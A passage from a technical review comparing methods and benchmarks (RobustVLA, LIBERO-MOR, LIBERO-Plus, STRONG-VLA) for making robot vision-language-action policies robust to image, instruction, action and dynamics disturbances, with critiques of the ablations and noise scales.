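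The instruction is part of the policy's observation, so a misspelt or ambiguous instruction is an observation perturbation. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot succeeds.

Two unrelated methods from late 2025 share the name RobustVLA. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues' *RobustVLA* uses reinforcement learning, while Guo and colleagues' *RobustVLA* uses only imitation learning.

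### Two penalties added to reinforcement learning

Hongyin Zhang and colleagues start from a trained VLA and tune it with PPO in a simulator that disturbs both images and actions. They add two penalties to the PPO loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\min\{\|\nabla_s \log\pi(a\mid s)\|^2,\,G\}\big] + \beta\,\mathbb E\big[\|\mu(s)-\mu_{\text{old}}(s)\|^2\big].$$

The first, the Jacobian penalty, is large when a small change in the observation $s$ greatly changes the probability of the chosen action. The constant $G$ caps the penalty, which is meant to make the policy less steep, as in the Lipschitz bound for the linear problem.

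The penalty measures steepness only indirectly. Suppose a policy has one action, whose mean has slope $k$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without the cap, the average penalty is $k^2/\sigma^2$. A slope of 2 and a $\sigma$ of 0.1 give 400. Halving the slope lowers this to 100, but so does doubling the noise, which leaves the policy as steep as before. The program computes the gradient for the network's internal representation of the input, because computing it for every pixel would take too much memory. The penalty therefore doesn't limit how far a rotated image can shift that representation.

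The second penalty is meant to protect against action noise. It compares the policy's mean action $\mu(s)$ with that of the previous version of the policy, so it discourages abrupt changes between training updates. It doesn't compare actions at successive time steps. The justification is a bound on the return lost under action noise, which is proportional to

$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_i \delta_i + \sigma\sqrt d.$$

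Here $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the starting model's distance from an expert, $\delta_i$ is the size of update $i$, and $\sigma\sqrt d$ comes from noise on $d$ action components. The penalty reduces only the $\delta_i$, which are unrelated to the noise. The bound is lowest when there are no updates, so it gives little reason to expect protection against disturbed actions in particular.

### Results under single and joint disturbances

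The table gives average success rates as percentages. OpenVLA-OFT is a VLA trained by imitation, and RIPT-VLA tunes it with reinforcement learning but without the penalties. The curriculum version of RobustVLA strengthens the training disturbances when the agent succeeds often and weakens them when it fails often.

| Model | Five image disturbances | Action noise, three levels | Image rotation and action noise |
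|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| RobustVLA with curriculum | 82.2 | 54.7 | 82.1 |

RobustVLA improved on OpenVLA-OFT by only 1.9 and 1.3 points under single disturbances. About three quarters of the first gain came from rotated images, where success rose from 75.1 to 82.6 per cent. The tables give no variation between training runs, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

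The gain under the joint disturbance looks much larger, but some models oddly did better on the Long tasks when action noise was added to image rotation. RIPT-VLA's success rate was 51.0 per cent with rotation alone and 72.2 per cent with both disturbances. Both versions of RobustVLA also scored 22 points higher with the added noise, while OpenVLA-OFT fell from 51.6 to 40.8 per cent, as expected. The reinforcement-trained models were probably trained under different conditions for the two tests, so the columns of the table may not describe the same agents.

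Hongyin Zhang and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn, and success fell both times. They tested this only on the Goal tasks, with image rotation and action noise together. Either penalty could have helped against the rotation, the noise or both, so the ablation can't show whether each one helps only against its own family of perturbations. Testing each single-penalty model under rotation alone and under noise alone would show this.

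### Which disturbances do the most harm

Guo and colleagues tested VLAs under 17 disturbances: five to actions, six to images, three to instructions and three to the environment. The environment disturbances are irrelevant objects, changed lighting and an external force on the robot. Only the force is clearly a dynamics perturbation. All training in the study is imitation learning from recorded demonstrations. Unlike the agents of Tessler and colleagues, the robot never carries out a disturbed action during training, so it gets no practice in recovering from one.

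They conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. In one test, they expressed every disturbance as a percentage of the largest value allowed. Action noise of 2.5 per cent lowered the success rate of $\pi_0$, a widely used VLA, to 52.4 per cent, and noise of 5 per cent made it fail completely. They attribute this to wrong actions taking the robot into situations missing from the demonstrations, where it makes further mistakes.

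A percentage of the allowed range still isn't a common unit, and the scale of the action noise is also unclear. The noise that made $\pi_0$ fail had a nominal size of 0.1, yet in the study's main table $\pi_0$ succeeded in 31.4 per cent of episodes under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the tests by Hongyin Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded in 77.5 per cent at a standard deviation of 0.1. These results are hard to reconcile unless the tests applied the noise on different scales.

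Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, which protects a VLA against visual disturbances by finding the image regions that affect it most and painting over irrelevant ones. Added to $\pi_0$, it raised average success by 4.0 points under image disturbances and by 0.0 points under non-visual ones. But BYOVLA edits images while the robot is running and leaves the policy unchanged, so there was little reason to expect it to help with disturbed motors. The result doesn't show whether training a policy on altered images would help with them. With another VLA, OpenVLA, BYOVLA also helped outside vision, raising average success under the three instruction disturbances from 55.4 to 62.4 per cent.

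### Training on inputs only or outputs only

Guo's own method has an output term and an input term, and removing one at a time is the closest thing to a cross-family test for VLAs. The output term searches for the change to a demonstrated action, up to 0.03 per component, that most increases the imitation loss, then trains the policy on both the changed and original actions. The input term perturbs the images or instruction and trains the policy to still output the demonstrated action.

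The table averages the published success rates for $\pi_0$ within each group. It leaves out lighting and irrelevant objects, which hardly affected the undefended model.

| Disturbance in testing | Undefended | Output term only | Input term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Images | 62.6 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Instructions | 80.9 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 |
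| External force | 37.1 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 40.8 |

Training on perturbed inputs protected against perturbed actions about half as well as training on perturbed outputs did. However, about 70 per cent of the gain from input training came from a single test, which added a constant offset to every action. Success on that test rose from 23.0 to 37.0 per cent, while success on the other four action tests rose by between 0.5 and 3.3 percentage points.

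In the other direction, output training didn't help against image disturbances on average. It lowered success under colour changes, rotation and shifted images by 8 to 11 points, but raised it with dead pixels from 20.8 to 40.8 per cent, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that robustness in one modality benefits others. The full method beat both reduced versions in 14 of the 17 tests. That shows the value of training on both inputs and outputs, but not that robustness to one transfers to the other. Output training's failure to protect against false images agrees with Erdem and Üre's finding for action-trained agents.

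The instruction results are harder to explain, because neither term helped alone but together they raised success by 7.6 points. The terms may reinforce each other, or results may vary by several points between training runs. If runs do vary that much, the four-point transfer from inputs to actions could also be chance. The study reports no repeated runs that would measure this variation.

No version of the method included the external force, a push of 200 newtons lasting about five time steps, in training. The output term alone raised success under this force by only 1.9 points. Training on altered action labels gave very little protection against changed dynamics here, but this doesn't contradict the earlier gains for agents that experienced disturbed actions and then faced a changed mass. The researchers left the external force out of the tests on a real robot arm because it could have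 damaged the hardware.

### Choosing what to train on

Guo and colleagues choose among the input disturbances with the upper confidence bound algorithm mentioned in the discussion of GRAD. At training step $n$, it picks the disturbance $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}},$$

where $r_i$ measures how much the disturbance has recently increased the imitation loss and $n_i$ counts how often the program has chosen it. Suppose that after 100 steps the program has chosen blur 40 times, with $r = 0.5$, and rotation 4 times, with $r = 0.1$. Blur scores 0.84 and rotation 1.17, so the program tries rotation next even though it has done less harm so far.

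Without this rule, average success under image disturbances fell from 90.0 to 75.6 per cent, while success under action disturbances stayed at 53.3 per cent. This is expected because the algorithm selects only among input disturbances. The output term is always present, and the researchers set the relative weight of the two terms by hand. The method therefore doesn't concentrate on observations, unlike Erdem and Üre's naive mixed adversary, but it also doesn't balance the families automatically.

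### Broader tests in 2026

In a larger comparison, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 disturbances at three strengths each. On average, the models kept 73.8 per cent of their undisturbed success under environment changes, 60.8 per cent under action disturbances, 56.4 per cent with altered instructions, 55.4 per cent with altered images and 54.0 per cent with false readings of the robot's own position. The models therefore tolerated action disturbances better than disturbances to any of the inputs, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found.

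The choice and strength of the disturbances could explain the disagreement. Guo's motion blur hardly affected $\pi_0$, which succeeded in 93.7 per cent of episodes with blur and 96.0 per cent without. Under the strongest blur in *LIBERO-MOR*, $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$, kept 0.5 per cent of its normal success rate. The action tests also differ, because *LIBERO-MOR* does not include a constant offset, the most harmful action disturbance for $\pi_0$ in Guo's tests. It does include delayed commands, under which the models kept 47.7 per cent of their normal success rate, and dropped commands, under which they kept 70.2 per cent.

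*LIBERO-MOR* also varies the mass and friction of objects between half and double their original values. The models kept 69.7 per cent of their success, so these changes did less harm than most of the others. This is a milder test than giving a walker a heavier torso, because the robot's body stays the same.

The seven models had very different weaknesses. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to less than 2 per cent of their normal success, while the other five kept between about 60 and 73 per cent. Chen and colleagues didn't train any model against disturbances, so their results show how vulnerable existing VLAs are but don't measure transfer of robustness.

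Robustness can also vary widely between types of observation perturbation. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another set of tests, varies the camera position, robot's starting pose, instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout, but adds no noise to the actions. On these tests, the success rate of a model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by only 0.5 percentage points under sensor noise and 1.6 under changed lighting. It fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8 per cent, when the camera position changed.

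A design change can make a policy more robust both to perturbed observations and to real changes in the robot's state. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its actions relative to a local frame inferred from its observations, instead of in fixed room coordinates. Its largest improvements on *LIBERO-Plus* were for a moved camera, which alters only the images, and a different starting pose, which alters the true state. Both perturbations change how a position in the image relates to the movement the arm has to make.

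Training against some input disturbances can also protect against others. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained VLAs by imitation on increasingly corrupted instructions, then on increasingly corrupted images, and finally on clean data. For OpenVLA, success improved by up to 12.6 points under the disturbances used in training and up to 7.8 points under new ones. For $\pi_0$, the gains were up to 16.5 and 5.6 points, respectively. All 28 disturbances in the study alter text or images, so the results don't show whether this protection extends to disturbed actions or changed dynamics.
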